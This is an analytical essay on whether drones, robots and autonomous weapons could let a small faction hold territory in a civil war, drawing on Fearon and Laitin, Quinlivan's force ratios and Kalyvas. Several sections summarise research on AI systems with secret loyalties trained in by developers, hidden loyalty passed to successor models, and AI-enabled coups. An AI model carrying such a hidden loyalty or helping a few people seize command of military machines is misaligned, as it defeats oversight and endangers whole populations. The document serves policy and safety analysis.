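# Automated weapons and whether a small faction could hold territory in a civil war

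## What armed groups have needed in order to hold territory

A civil war is a sustained armed conflict inside one state, between its government and an organised opponent or between factions that each claim to be the government. Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, counted roughly 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, compared with 25 interstate wars, and conservatively estimated that the civil wars killed 16.2 million people, five times the interstate toll. The sides usually fight over territorial control, which is the lasting ability to move, police, tax and give orders in a place while keeping rivals from doing so.

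Armed groups have traditionally needed large numbers of fighters to hold territory. They have also needed low-level cooperation, meaning the daily compliance of soldiers, technicians, clerks, suppliers and residents. Drones, ground robots and autonomous weapons raise the question of whether a small faction loyal to a single leader could now manage with much less of both. The debate is hard to follow without defined terms, partly because people use "taking" a place to mean several different things.

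### Coups, rebellions and civil wars

A coup is an attempt to seize the centre of a state quickly, usually by people who already hold positions inside it, such as army officers, a presidential guard or a security service. The plotters try to capture the head of government, the main ministries, the army's headquarters and the broadcaster within hours or days. A few hundred people may be enough, because the plotters expect everyone else, including provincial tax offices, police stations and the power company, to keep working and take orders from new people. If they refuse, or if half the army stays with the old government, the plotters hold little more than some buildings in the capital.

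In a rebellion, an organised group outside the government takes up arms against its authority, often far from the capital. Political scientists generally call the conflict a civil war once the number of deaths passes some threshold. Fearon and Laitin required at least 1,000 deaths over the whole conflict, an average of at least 100 a year, and at least 100 dead on each side. The last condition excludes massacres of people who had no organised means of fighting back.

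Civil war can also break out between parts of a state's own forces. Sudan's war, which began in 2023, set the regular army against the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that had been an arm of the state. A coup that only partly succeeds can start this kind of war, and this is the route that matters most for a loyal faction. A loyal faction is a small group, inside or outside the state, that follows one leader and uses force for that leader. It might seize the capital overnight but meet resistance everywhere else. It would then have to hold territory among people who have not agreed to obey it, which a coup is meant to avoid.

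### Destroying, denying and controlling

Destroying an enemy means killing fighters, wrecking vehicles and breaking up units. Area denial means making a place too dangerous for an opponent to use, without governing it. Mines on a road or artillery within range of a bridge can do this. The side denying the area may have nobody there, and may be unable to use the place itself.

A rebel group with enough drones to burn every army truck that approaches a market town could destroy much of the army's transport and keep the army off the road without governing the town. The government's mayor might still chair the council, while traders pay taxes to the old treasury and the police arrest anyone who speaks up for the rebels. An armed group can also run a district for years without ever defeating the national army, if the army has reasons to stay away.

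Military writing on stability operations, which restore and keep order where civil authority has broken down, makes the same distinction. *Force Size and Stability Operations* (Washington Examiner, 2006) quotes the RAND analyst James Quinlivan, who described the aim as "not to destroy an enemy but to provide security for residents". He had in mind foreign troops supporting a local government. A faction ruling for its own benefit might care much less about residents' security, but it would still need them to open their shops, pay what it demands and not work for the enemy.

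### An ordinary day in a captured town

An armed group that took a town of 50,000 people three weeks ago might still need fighters at checkpoints on eight roads to check identity papers and search vans, even on a day without a battle. If each checkpoint has six people on duty at all hours, three shifts require 18 people, and cover for sickness and leave raises that to more than 20. The eight checkpoints therefore need at least 160 people, not counting patrols. The group also needs guards for the waterworks, the fuel depot, the jail and the commander's house, and a reserve in case a checkpoint is attacked.

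Most of the daily work of holding territory is routine administration. When two men dispute the ownership of a motorcycle, someone whom both will obey has to decide. To collect the weekly market tax, the group needs the ledger of stallholders, and preferably the clerk who kept it for the previous government. When a transformer fails, the only crew who know the local network may be municipal employees who haven't been paid this month. Fearon and Laitin describe rebels in weak states as would-be rulers who supply "a rough local justice" and claim the power to tax.

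Scholars of civil war use the term "collaboration" for the help that residents give an armed group, above all information, and the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas built a theory of control around it. For example, a resident might tell a patrol leader that a neighbour's cousin, a former policeman, has come back and is sleeping in the cellar. Without that information, the patrol could either search every house on the street, which would take a lot of time and lose much of the residents' goodwill, or leave the cousin where he is.

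An armed group also needs its own fighters and workers to obey. Sentries have to stay awake, drivers have to deliver the fuel, and a mechanic could repair a truck in a day or take a week. Any of them may defect, meaning refuse orders, desert or change sides. Each has little power alone, but a leader who loses enough of them at once loses the town, so even a brutal commander has to keep paying, persuading or frightening a large number of people. The group needs fewer people where residents cooperate. A handful of police may be enough if residents report strangers and settle their quarrels in the group's new court, but the group needs a guard on every street if residents shelter the enemy.

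### How many people it takes

Analysts measure the first of these needs with the force ratio, the number of security personnel per 1,000 residents of a territory. They reason that the force needed to keep order depends more on how many people need protecting or watching than on how many guerrillas there are. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, took this reasoning from counterinsurgency practitioners. He quoted Richard Clutterbuck, who wrote about the British campaign in Malaya and called the claim that one guerrilla ties down ten or twelve soldiers a "dangerous illusion". Quinlivan expected the static force, which guards residents and cuts the guerrillas off from them, to outnumber the force that goes out to fight.

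His article then surveyed past operations, counting soldiers and police together. He used peacetime policing in the United States, about 2.3 sworn officers per 1,000 residents, as a minimum.

| Operation in Quinlivan's survey | Security force | Residents | Force ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constabulary, occupied Germany | one for every 450 civilians | most of the American Zone | 2.2 |
| UN mission in Cambodia | about 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
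| Indian campaign in Punjab | about 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| British campaign in Malaya, early 1950s | over 111,000 | 5.5 million | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland | about 32,000 | 1.6 million | about 20 |

The top two rows show that the ratio alone is a poor guide to how much a force can do. In Germany, Quinlivan judged 2.2 per 1,000 entirely adequate for keeping public order and suppressing the black market. In Cambodia, the same ratio left the UN with no presence of its own outside the large population centres and no plausible way to coerce or protect anyone. The tasks differed, but a force of a given size can also do much more where people have stopped fighting. The German state had surrendered and organised resistance had all but ended, while the Cambodian factions still had their armies.

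Human rights organisations accused Indian forces in Punjab of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. Quinlivan commented that even such a punitive campaign, against militants with some popular support, had needed a large force. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the idea that a small faction can hold territory if it is willing to be cruel.

In Malaya, nearly two-thirds of the full-time force were police and special constables, most of them recruited locally. Quinlivan left out a part-time Home Guard of 210,000, not all of whom were armed or active at any one time. Including them would raise the ratio to nearly 60 per 1,000. The British could not have reached 20 per 1,000 without the cooperation of much of the population they were policing.

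The rule of thumb that success takes about 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents grew out of Quinlivan's 1995 survey, but the article does not contain it. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) attributes the rule to Quinlivan, as a conclusion from 13 historical cases. He called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and noted that their results did not always amount to success. His own worked example, a city of one million, used ten per 1,000, and he calculated that even this could require about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions.

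The figure of 20 acquired its political weight in 2003, during the argument over Iraq. Quinlivan published an update, which appeared in the *RAND Review* issue by Dobbins, Quinlivan and colleagues (2003), and the sum that the Dupuy Institute reports from it is simple: 25 million Iraqis at 20 per 1,000 make 500,000 foreign troops. General Eric Shinseki, then the US Army's chief of staff, told Congress that stabilising the country would take "several hundred thousand". For a region of one million people the same rule gives

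1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 personnel.

For a population of one million, a ratio of ten per 1,000 requires a force of 10,000, and the German ratio of 2.2 per 1,000 requires 2,200. These totals include people who are off duty. With three shifts a day, no more than about a third would be on duty at any moment. Foreign armies also have to rotate units home. Quinlivan calculated that if a third of a force is deployed at a time on six-month tours, each soldier returns to the field after a year at home. A local faction doesn't need this rotation, but it still has to work in shifts.

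In *Troop Density*, a historical study for the US Army, McGrath re-examined the rule of 20 troops per 1,000 residents against seven military operations and found that it rested on questionable assumptions. One regression analysis of counterinsurgency put the probability of success at 50 per cent with 16 troops per 1,000 residents and at 75 per cent with 40. On that estimate, a force that meets the rule of 20 has only slightly better than even odds. Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, reviewed several recent studies and reported that they generally agree that more manpower is associated with better outcomes. It seems fair to treat 20,000 troops for a region of one million as an indication of scale, not as a threshold that determines whether a faction of 5,000 fails or one of 25,000 succeeds. Quinlivan himself thought that having enough troops was necessary for success but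 never sufficient.

All of these ratios also come from governments and foreign armies that were trying to restore order before cheap drones were available. Those forces used rifles, radios and vehicles, so the ratios cannot show how many people the same work would take with other tools.

### Why small rebel forces survive

Small bands have kept many civil wars going, even if holding a region takes thousands of people. Fearon and Laitin offer the best-known explanation. They define insurgency as a way of fighting in which "small, lightly armed bands" wage guerrilla war from rural bases, and they argue that it can serve almost any cause, from communism to the diamond trade. They used data on 161 countries to study which features of a country predict the outbreak of civil war.

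Fearon and Laitin found that civil war was more likely to break out under conditions that help a small force survive: poverty, political instability, rough terrain and a large population. Ethnic and religious diversity did not predict it once they took income per head into account, and nor did the usual measures of grievance, such as a lack of democracy or civil liberties. They read poverty chiefly as a sign of a weak state, with few police and an army that answers attacks with indiscriminate reprisals that drive bystanders to the rebels. Poverty also makes recruits easier to find. Upheaval at the centre, or the sudden loss of a foreign patron, can weaken the government further. Mountains, a large population and better local knowledge than the government's all help rebels hide, while camps, money and training abroad help them last. Fearon and Laitin accept that grievances often motivate the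 people who fight, but they think grievances are too common to explain where war breaks out, and that a small number of determined people may be enough to start one.

A small faction does not need a mass movement to start a civil war or keep one going. The median civil war in the data lasted about six years, and because new wars began faster than old ones ended (2.31 a year against 1.85), the average age of the wars in progress rose from two years in 1947 to about 15 in 1999. But small insurgent forces lasted largely by staying out of the government's reach. Guerrillas in the hills choose when to appear, while the government has to guard every bridge and police station against them. Once they run a town, the guerrillas have to guard checkpoints and a courthouse whose locations the government knows. The small size of many insurgent forces is therefore good evidence that a small faction can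 start and prolong a war, but weak evidence that it can rule a place.

### The machines

*How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) says that a would-be rebel group needs a motive, manpower and firepower before it can fight. Drones have most visibly changed the price of firepower. According to the article, commercial models cost from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, whereas a military helicopter such as the Mi-17 costs several million and a fighter jet such as the MiG-29 tens of millions. It is harder to say whether machines can also replace manpower, and the answer may differ from one class of machine to another.

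A drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a person steers from a distance or that flies partly under software control. Small, short-range drones include the quadcopters that hobbyists and film crews use. Armed groups fly them to watch roads, correct artillery fire and drop small explosives. The pilot of a first-person-view drone sees through its camera and flies it into the target, so each strike uses up a drone. Small drones typically stay up for minutes and reach a few kilometres, sometimes a few tens, so their crews have to live fairly near the fighting. Many depend on a radio link, which an opponent can jam.

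Medium-altitude long-endurance drones, such as Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, Iran's Mohajer-6 and China's Wing Loong II, are closer to light aircraft. They can circle several kilometres up for many hours and fire guided weapons at targets far from their base. They also need an airstrip, a ground station, trained crews and a supply of munitions, usually from a foreign state, and a capable air defence can shoot them down. One-way attack drones, such as Iran's Shahed-136, fall between the two classes. They can fly hundreds of kilometres to a fixed target, such as a refinery or a barracks, and explode there, but they cannot search vehicles.

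Ground robots are uncrewed land vehicles, usually on wheels or tracks, that carry supplies, evacuate wounded soldiers, lay mines or fire weapons. They can haul more than a small drone and stay in one position for a long time. They have difficulty crossing mud, rubble, ditches and stairs, and a person generally drives them by remote control.

Weapons can have different degrees of autonomy, and using the same word for all of them causes confusion. Under plain remote control, a person steers the machine throughout. With some automation, software keeps the aircraft stable and follows a route while a person decides what to attack. Some drones can complete the last stretch of an attack alone after an operator marks the target, even if the radio link fails. In a supervised system, the software also picks targets, while a person watches and can call off the strike. An autonomous weapon, once activated,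 selects and attacks targets without further human action. Each step reduces the attention a machine needs, so one operator might eventually direct many machines. Today, one machine often needs its own operator, and sometimes a whole crew.

Operational autonomy, by contrast, is the ability of a whole force to fuel, arm, repair, move and resupply itself without people. No current force has it in full. A faction whose drones choose all their own targets could still depend on technicians to change the batteries, traders to find spare motors and drivers to bring these supplies to the front.

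## The case that machines could let a small loyal faction hold territory

Force ratios from past campaigns are measured in people, because only people could stand at a checkpoint or search a van. Several writers now argue that a leader with enough obedient machines could do without most soldiers, and later without most of the civilians whose cooperation armed rule has depended on. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a detailed version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. Like many who hold this view, they write about coups. A faction in a civil war also has to hold ground against armed rivals, and the argument for that case rests on five premises.

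### Five premises

1. Machines can replace soldiers. Drones, ground robots and autonomous weapons can do the fighting, guarding and policing that now take thousands of people.
2. The machines obey whoever holds command of them. They do not desert, change sides or refuse to fire on a crowd.
3. They cost less than soldiers at scale, so a faction can buy a force that it could never recruit.
4. Sensors and software can replace patrols and informers, so the faction can find its enemies without residents' help.
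5. Automated labour can replace the civilians who could strike, from truck drivers to the crew that repairs the transformers.

Davidson and his co-authors claim that machines can replace soldiers, meaning future AI systems able to run robots that do everything a human soldier or manual labourer does. They expect militaries to adopt such systems even if commanders are wary, because a state that holds back may fall behind its rivals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contains the same forecast, on the grounds that AI systems are faster than human operators, potentially cheaper and free of human limitations. If the forecast is right, the state would pay for the machines and deploy them, and a faction inside it would only have to gain command of them rather than build its own robot army.

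Obedience matters because human soldiers and police restrain the governments they serve. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways they do this. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population from which it draws its forces, those forces may overthrow it or stand by while others do. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. Machines have no family ties to the people they are used against. But obeying whoever holds command is different from being loyal to a leader. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack could not only disable an automated army but also give the attacker control of it.

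Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and that this could fall below $1 once factories mass-produce them. The checkpoints around the captured town have 48 posts to fill at all hours, or about 420,000 hours of guarding a year. Robots able to do the job would cost roughly $7.6 million a year at $18 an hour and $420,000 at $1. Assuming a wage of $200 a month, the group's 160 checkpoint fighters would cost $384,000 a year.

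On these figures, the robots cost about twenty times as much as the militia at the 2025 price and roughly the same as its wages at the hoped-for price. Food, rifles and housing would add to the cost of the fighters, but civil wars break out mostly in poor countries, as Fearon and Laitin found, and fighters are cheapest there. The premise is more plausible in a rich country, where a single soldier costs tens of thousands of dollars a year. It also matters less to a leader who has money but cannot find 160 people he trusts at any wage.

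Sensors and software would have to supply the information that residents now give a patrol leader. *Gradual Disempowerment* forecasts surveillance that is much larger in scale, more pervasive and more accurate, and a Forethought paper predicts that loyal AI systems in government would help a ruler target political opponents. Both assume an established government, which already has identity registers, phone networks and cameras. A faction that took a town three weeks ago may have none of these. A street camera might film a former policeman on his way to a relative's cellar, but the software would need his face on file and some reason to treat him as an enemy.

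The last premise is that a faction could hold territory even if civilians refused to work. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP), Davidson gives the example of Ghana. He says discontent there was so widespread that a military regime ended up handing power back to a more democratic government, because the soldiers could not run the country without everyone else. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI would change this, since a regime could replace the people who refused to cooperate. In a territory at war, their work would include driving fuel trucks along bad roads and replacing burnt-out transformers, so this premise depends on capable robots at least as much as on software.

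The premises can fail separately, and a faction's prospects depend on how many of them hold.

| What holds | What the faction could do | Whom it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace soldiers and obey command | Seize buildings, win battles, close roads, guard a few valuable sites | Informers, clerks, repair crews, suppliers, and someone to pay for a costly force |
| The machines also cost less than soldiers | Post a guard at every crossroads in a large region | Residents who reveal whom to stop, and workers who keep the place running |
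| Sensors and software also replace patrols and informers | Find and punish opponents without residents' help | Workers who keep the place running |
| Automated labour also replaces civilians | Hold territory whatever residents do | A handful of people in command |

If all five premises hold, the territory a faction can hold is limited by its machines, energy and raw materials, and no longer by its number of people. A few dozen people could in principle control a region of one million, where the rule of 20 per 1,000 would require 20,000 security personnel. Residents might hate their rulers, but the faction would not need their information, labour or recruits, so withholding them would not weaken it. The faction might not want to govern the residents, and could drive them out or leave them to fend for themselves. It could still lose to a rival with more machines, or to someone who took over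 its command system.

Suppose instead that machines can replace soldiers and reliably follow orders, but stay expensive, cannot distinguish a trader from a guerrilla, and depend on human workers. The leader no longer has to fear mutiny. He can storm a ministry, defeat an army column, make a highway impassable, or guard a palace, port or oil terminal, where few people live. Towns are much harder to hold because he needs residents to tell him whom the machines should stop, and the market clerk and the electricians can still work slowly or leave. He can order violence that a human sentry might refuse to carry out, but often without knowing who the targets are. He can keep enemies out of some areas and hold some strongholds, but he still has to bargain with residents for everything else.

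### From mass armies to robot armies

The political claim behind these premises predates drones. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski connected inequality with what he called the military participation ratio, the share of a population that a society uses for war. Rulers whose armies win by numbers need ordinary people to fight and have to offer them something in return. But if a few expensively equipped warriors can beat a crowd, as armoured horsemen often could, they can keep most of the wealth and standing for themselves. Mass armies make it risky for a ruler to ignore the people who fill the ranks, though they do not necessarily make people free, since twentieth-century dictatorships conscripted millions.

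*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, uses data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 to study why armies grew and shrank. It attributes the mass army of the nineteenth century to the railway, which could move and supply huge numbers of men, and its decline in the late twentieth century to weapons that deliver explosives precisely from a distance. If Andreski was also right, ordinary people should have started losing bargaining power decades before anyone proposed a robot soldier.

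Political history since then only weakly supports this combined thesis. Britain, France and the United States all ended conscription, and their citizens kept the vote. The effect may be slow, or rulers may still have needed people as workers and taxpayers, which would explain why the modern argument has to include automated labour. Precision weapons also seem to have reduced the number of soldiers needed for battle more than the number needed afterwards. The United States had the most advanced precision weapons in 2003, yet General Shinseki still expected that occupying Iraq would require a huge force.

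Human Rights Watch raised a narrower worry in *Losing Humanity* (2012), its report against fully autonomous weapons. An autocrat with such weapons would have less reason to fear a mutiny. Even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, but a machine would not identify with its victims and would carry out the order.

Noah Smith's *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014), which Quartz published as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, connects this worry to the older thesis about mass armies. Smith argues that warriors with lifelong training ruled the medieval battlefield until a farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could shoot one off his horse. After that, military success depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people, and he calls the result "People Power". Bombers and tanks can destroy infantry, but he argues that they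 cost so much that guerrillas with cheap AK-47s can outlast a rich state, citing the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. He argues that even Stalin and Mao had to win popular support to keep power.

Smith thinks this age will end when autonomous drones become "cheaper than infantry at any scale". He acknowledged that the drones of 2014 were remote-controlled, but expected machines that could fight people by themselves within a couple of decades. Their owners, the "Robot Lords", could then ignore public opinion permanently. He compares them to governments that live off oil and gas, which don't depend on their people's labour and spend heavily on preventing revolt. In his darkest scenario, the rich live in walled compounds while swarms of robots keep a starving majority off the farms and mines. The rich would then control territory with almost no cooperation from anyone outside their walls.

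The essay is a thought experiment without cost figures or recent cases, and its history raises a difficulty that Smith leaves unresolved. He says the gun favoured the many because it was cheap and easy to learn, but a small drone is also cheap and fairly easy to learn. Autonomy could favour the few because once weapons can operate without people, the size of an army depends on how much its owner can spend rather than how many people will fight for him. A remote-controlled drone that needs its own pilot does not have this effect, however little it costs.

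*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, applies similar reasoning to states. It argues that competition between great powers has required weapons so expensive that only systems their inhabitants widely believed in could supply enough of them, but that mass-produced smart weapons might let an unpopular government arm itself as well as a popular one. It also predicts that robot soldiers will follow orders that human soldiers would balk at.

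### Loyal machines in the Forethought report

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar go further than these essays by asking how a particular small group could come to command the machines. They assume AI systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can also do physical work through robots. They estimate that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of such systems. In April 2025 they wrote that all the dangers they describe depend on AI much more advanced than what then existed, and that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years.

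The danger most relevant to a loyal faction is what "AI-Enabled Coups" calls singular loyalty, in which AI systems that have replaced human employees or soldiers openly serve one person or a small group. The paper says this is unlikely to happen by default, since lawyers, legislators and the public would press for machines that follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can argue that military machines should follow his orders. A machine trained to obey both the law and the commander may carry out an illegal order if its designers never settle which comes first. A war scare could also rush the machines into service before anyone has settled this.

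In the AXRP interview, Davidson adds that current American law might permit robots to follow the president's instructions without further checks, even though this would go against the Constitution's evident purpose. A president who used robots this way would act openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step. Opponents would have to defeat him politically before the machines were in place.

Machines with a secret loyalty appear to serve an institution while actually serving someone else. The authors think executives of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this, because one compromised generation of systems could help build the next and pass on the hidden loyalty, eventually into military equipment. They concede that the deception developers could train into AI systems in 2025 was basic and easy to discover, and that detection methods will improve too. But they worry that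 outside inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

Exclusive access concerns who has the best AI, whatever the machines' loyalties. A few people with sole use of systems far better than everyone else's could outplan their opponents or break into the state's military systems. They could also design and manufacture new weapons without the large human workforce that would normally make a private army impossible to hide. Of the report's four routes to a coup with military AI, only this secret build-up works in a state whose army has not already deployed military AI.

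The faction in these scenarios is a group of insiders. Forethought names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their firm's newest system, and who might start seeking power in the course of ordinary work, without having planned to. It contrasts this with traditional coups, which require many human conspirators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds a country's foreign enemies to the list and imagines a dictator whose automated police force can suppress uprisings. In a civil war, these scenarios fit a faction that starts within the state, takes over part of its forces and then meets resistance, rather than one that starts as a guerrilla movement.

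Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, doubted in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" whether political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder, his main concern about fully autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people operate a drone army. Business Today (2026) reported in March that he had said a very small group, or even one leader, could theoretically control 10 million drones.

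Under the rule of 20 security personnel per 1,000 people, a country of 300 million would need 6 million. Ten million drones would be more than enough if each could do one person's work, but a drone that can kill a rioter may be unable to question a witness or settle a dispute over a motorcycle. Amodei's figure illustrates how control over violence could become concentrated, but it does not show how much governing such a force could do.

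Davidson himself doubts that a robot army would be as simple to command as the scenarios suggest. He told AXRP that robots replacing soldiers one for one was a "simplification". He expects a force in which hundreds of specialised AI systems run hundreds of kinds of equipment, while contractors and security officers look for flaws. An AI company might find it too hard to gain hidden control over all of it. This doubt applies mainly to secret loyalty, since a head of state who openly demands obedience need not hide anything from the inspectors.

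Whether the machines obey is also partly a political choice. The Forethought paper recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, spread command over several officials, and let no single person direct enough machines to stage a coup. It also favors autonomous systems that refuse some orders even when a commander insists the orders are legal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* raises a similar concern about relations between states. It credits human control with helping to avert nuclear war, asks whether military AI can leave room for human disobedience, and suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in command of their weapons. If governments adopted and enforced such rules, a would-be dictator would inherit machines that did not simply obey whoever gave the order.

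### Why a few battalions can win a coup

According to Forethought, the danger exists even if only part of an army is automated, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. It cites three cases from the political scientist Erica De Bruin: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey in 1967, and only 10 carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. Forethought explains that other forces may stand aside because they fear bloodshed, because the plotters have intimidated key people or seem to have popular support, or because nobody understands what is happening until it is over.

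In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, to explain the logic. Soldiers generally don't want to kill their colleagues and want to end up on the winning side, so each watches what the others seem likely to do. Plotters who capture the broadcaster and announce that the army is behind them can make the claim come true if nobody contradicts them. When the interviewer asks how a third of an army could beat the other two-thirds, Davidson agrees that it could not if the two-thirds knew they were united. But a minority wins when members of the majority are unsure of one another and keep quiet.

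A civil war begins when this bluff fails. In Gabon, the result depended on whether other forces fought back. The 150 soldiers were enough to capture President M'Ba, whose own army did not resist, but French troops defeated them and restored him within days. The footnote dates the coup to 1963, but it took place in February 1964.

In one of Davidson's examples, 10 per cent of an automated army is secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent defaults to inaction in a constitutional crisis, so the loyal machines win unopposed. If half of the other machines fought back, they would outnumber the plotter's by four and a half to one. Better tactics, weapons or position might overcome that disadvantage, but the plotter would have to win battles, which the few-battalions cases do not show a small force doing.

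Holding territory in a civil war also takes longer and covers more ground than a coup. Coup plotters need their force for a day or two in a few parts of the capital, because they count on the rest of the state to keep working. In a civil war that lasts years, a faction has to replace the machines it loses, protect the roads that bring in new ones, and govern towns where some residents are helping the other side. A force of 500 loyal machines that was enough to secure the ministries on the first night might not be enough to cover the checkpoints of a single province a month later.

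The best defense of the Forethought paper's argument is that automation could also keep the other forces out of the fight. According to the paper, a head of state who cannot make every military AI system fight for him may still be able to stop those systems from opposing him. If an army consisted almost entirely of machines under one command, a coup might leave nobody with the means to start a civil war, and the small faction would face only unarmed residents.

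That outcome becomes less likely with every regiment still made up of people, every provincial police force with a separate chain of command and every foreign ally willing to send troops. If the plotters take the capital and then meet such forces, they still have loyal machines, but they no longer benefit from the widespread hesitation that made a small force sufficient. They also need to know who in each town is sheltering the enemy and to keep food and electricity flowing to people who may want them gone, and obedient weapons alone can't do either.

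## The case that territory is still held by people

People who doubt that automated weapons could hold a region draw on two bodies of research. Scholars of civil war have explained why an armed group needs residents to identify its enemies, and why residents will do so only where the group can protect them. Military researchers have tried to explain why infantry still matters after a century of increasingly deadly weapons.

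### Why collaboration follows control

The leading theory of control is from Kalyvas's *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). He begins by noting that a civil war divides sovereignty. The government rules some areas, the insurgents rule others, and both have some power in the rest. These areas rarely form neat blocks. He cites the journalist Mark Danner's description of northern Morazán in El Salvador, where some villages belonged to the government, some to the guerrillas, and some to neither or both.

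Kalyvas divides the range from full government control to full insurgent control into five zones. They differ mainly in who can be physically present, and when. In zone 1 the government has a permanent garrison and the insurgents cannot get in. In zone 2 the government is still much stronger, but insurgents visit at night or keep a secret cell. In zone 3 both sides come and go, and neither can keep the other out. In zone 4 the insurgents are dominant and the government has only the limited access that insurgents have in zone 2. In zone 5 the insurgents rule alone.

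Kalyvas argues that once a civil war is under way, residents support an armed group mostly because it controls their village, rather than the other way around. Most people want above all to survive. A farmer who dislikes the rebels may still see them every day, pay them tax and know that the army won't be back before winter. The rebels can punish him, reward him and protect him from the army, while the army can only make promises, so he will probably help the rebels. Loyalties matter more at the start, when a group needs its first willing helpers.

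If Kalyvas is right, a loyal faction doesn't have to be popular before it rules, because even a hated group can expect collaboration once it has established control by force. Establishing that control is difficult while a rival is still active.

### Why selective violence needs informers

An armed group has to stop residents from helping its rival. Kalyvas distinguishes two kinds of violence it might use. Selective violence punishes a particular person for something they did, such as hiding a guerrilla. Indiscriminate violence hits people for belonging to a group, such as the residents of the village nearest to an ambush. Selective violence can deter people because they can stay safe by not helping the enemy. If an army shells the whole village regardless of what anyone does, a young man may be safer in the hills with the rebels than at home.

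To be selective, the group has to know who did what. Residents usually know, and they denounce their neighbours out of conviction, for a reward or to settle a private quarrel. But informing is dangerous, since the victim's relatives or the rival side may find out who talked. How much residents will tell therefore depends on who controls the village.

| Zone | Who is present | What residents do | Selective violence that Kalyvas expects |
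|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government only | Can inform safely, but few of the insurgents' helpers remain | Little |
| 2 | Mostly government | Inform on the insurgents' helpers | Much, by the government |
| 3 | Both sides equally | Keep quiet, because either side may return tonight | Little |
| 4 | Mostly insurgents | Inform on the government's helpers | Much, by the insurgents |
| 5 | Insurgents only | Can inform safely, but few of the government's helpers remain | Little |

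Although the two sides are most evenly matched in zone 3, Kalyvas expects little selective killing there because nobody dares to inform on others.

Kalyvas tested the theory mainly in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece where a communist-led resistance fought the German occupiers and their Greek allies in 1943 and 1944. He reconstructed what happened in every village from interviews, court archives and other histories. Selective killings were concentrated in villages where one side was dominant but lacked full control, and few happened in evenly contested ones. He quotes a member of a rebel local committee on how the partisans chose their victims: "If arrests took place, this meant that we were the denouncers."

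Comparing villages within one region is a good design because they shared a culture, an economy and a war. But Kalyvas had to judge decades later who had controlled each village, and killings can change who is in control, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. The study also covers only one region in one war. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012) reviews later research, some of which challenged or refined his model.

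### Many weapons and few people

Suppose a faction with 300 people and 5,000 armed drones wants to hold a district of 60 villages. If it spreads its people evenly, each village gets five, and if they work in three shifts, fewer than two are on duty at any hour. If it puts everyone in ten villages, it has nobody living in the other fifty. The drones can reach every village within minutes and destroy any truck or any group carrying rifles.

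In Kalyvas's terms, though, the fifty villages are probably in zone 3 at best. A rival organiser can arrive on foot as a visiting relative. A resident who recognises him could report him by phone, but she has to consider who will protect her from his allies once the drone has left.

A force like this would also be tempted to use indiscriminate violence. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas considers several explanations for why armed groups so often use it even when it works against them, including ignorance, institutional constraints and gaps in the data. His main explanation is that it takes far fewer resources than selective violence. Drones further reduce the resources needed to kill people, but do much less to reduce those needed to find out whom to kill.

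Kalyvas claims only that indiscriminate violence backfires when people can turn to a rival able to shelter them. A faction that has defeated every rival might keep residents quiet through terror, and if it drives them out, it no longer needs informers. The theory is therefore a strong objection to the idea that a small faction could control a region it is still fighting for, and a weaker one once the faction has won. The evidence from Greek villages also can't settle whether a robot at the crossroads would make informers feel as confident as a garrison would.

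### Biddle's modern system

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, asked in his book *Military Power* (2004) how armies have managed to take ground since the early twentieth century. Shortly before the First World War, guns became so fast, plentiful and accurate that soldiers who crossed open ground in the old way died in huge numbers. Armies had to find other ways to advance, and Biddle calls the methods they settled on the "modern system".

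The methods all reduce the number of soldiers an enemy can see and hit. Troops disperse so that one shell kills few of them, take cover behind earth or concrete, and hide from observers. When they have to move, other troops suppress the defenders by firing so heavily that the defenders keep their heads down. Combined arms means using different weapons together so that each protects the others. For example, infantry can attack the missile team that would destroy a tank, while the tank destroys the machine gun that would stop the infantry. Small units have to do much of this on their own initiative, because no commander can direct scattered groups from the rear. Armies also defend in depth, keep reserves and concentrate their forces at a few chosen points.

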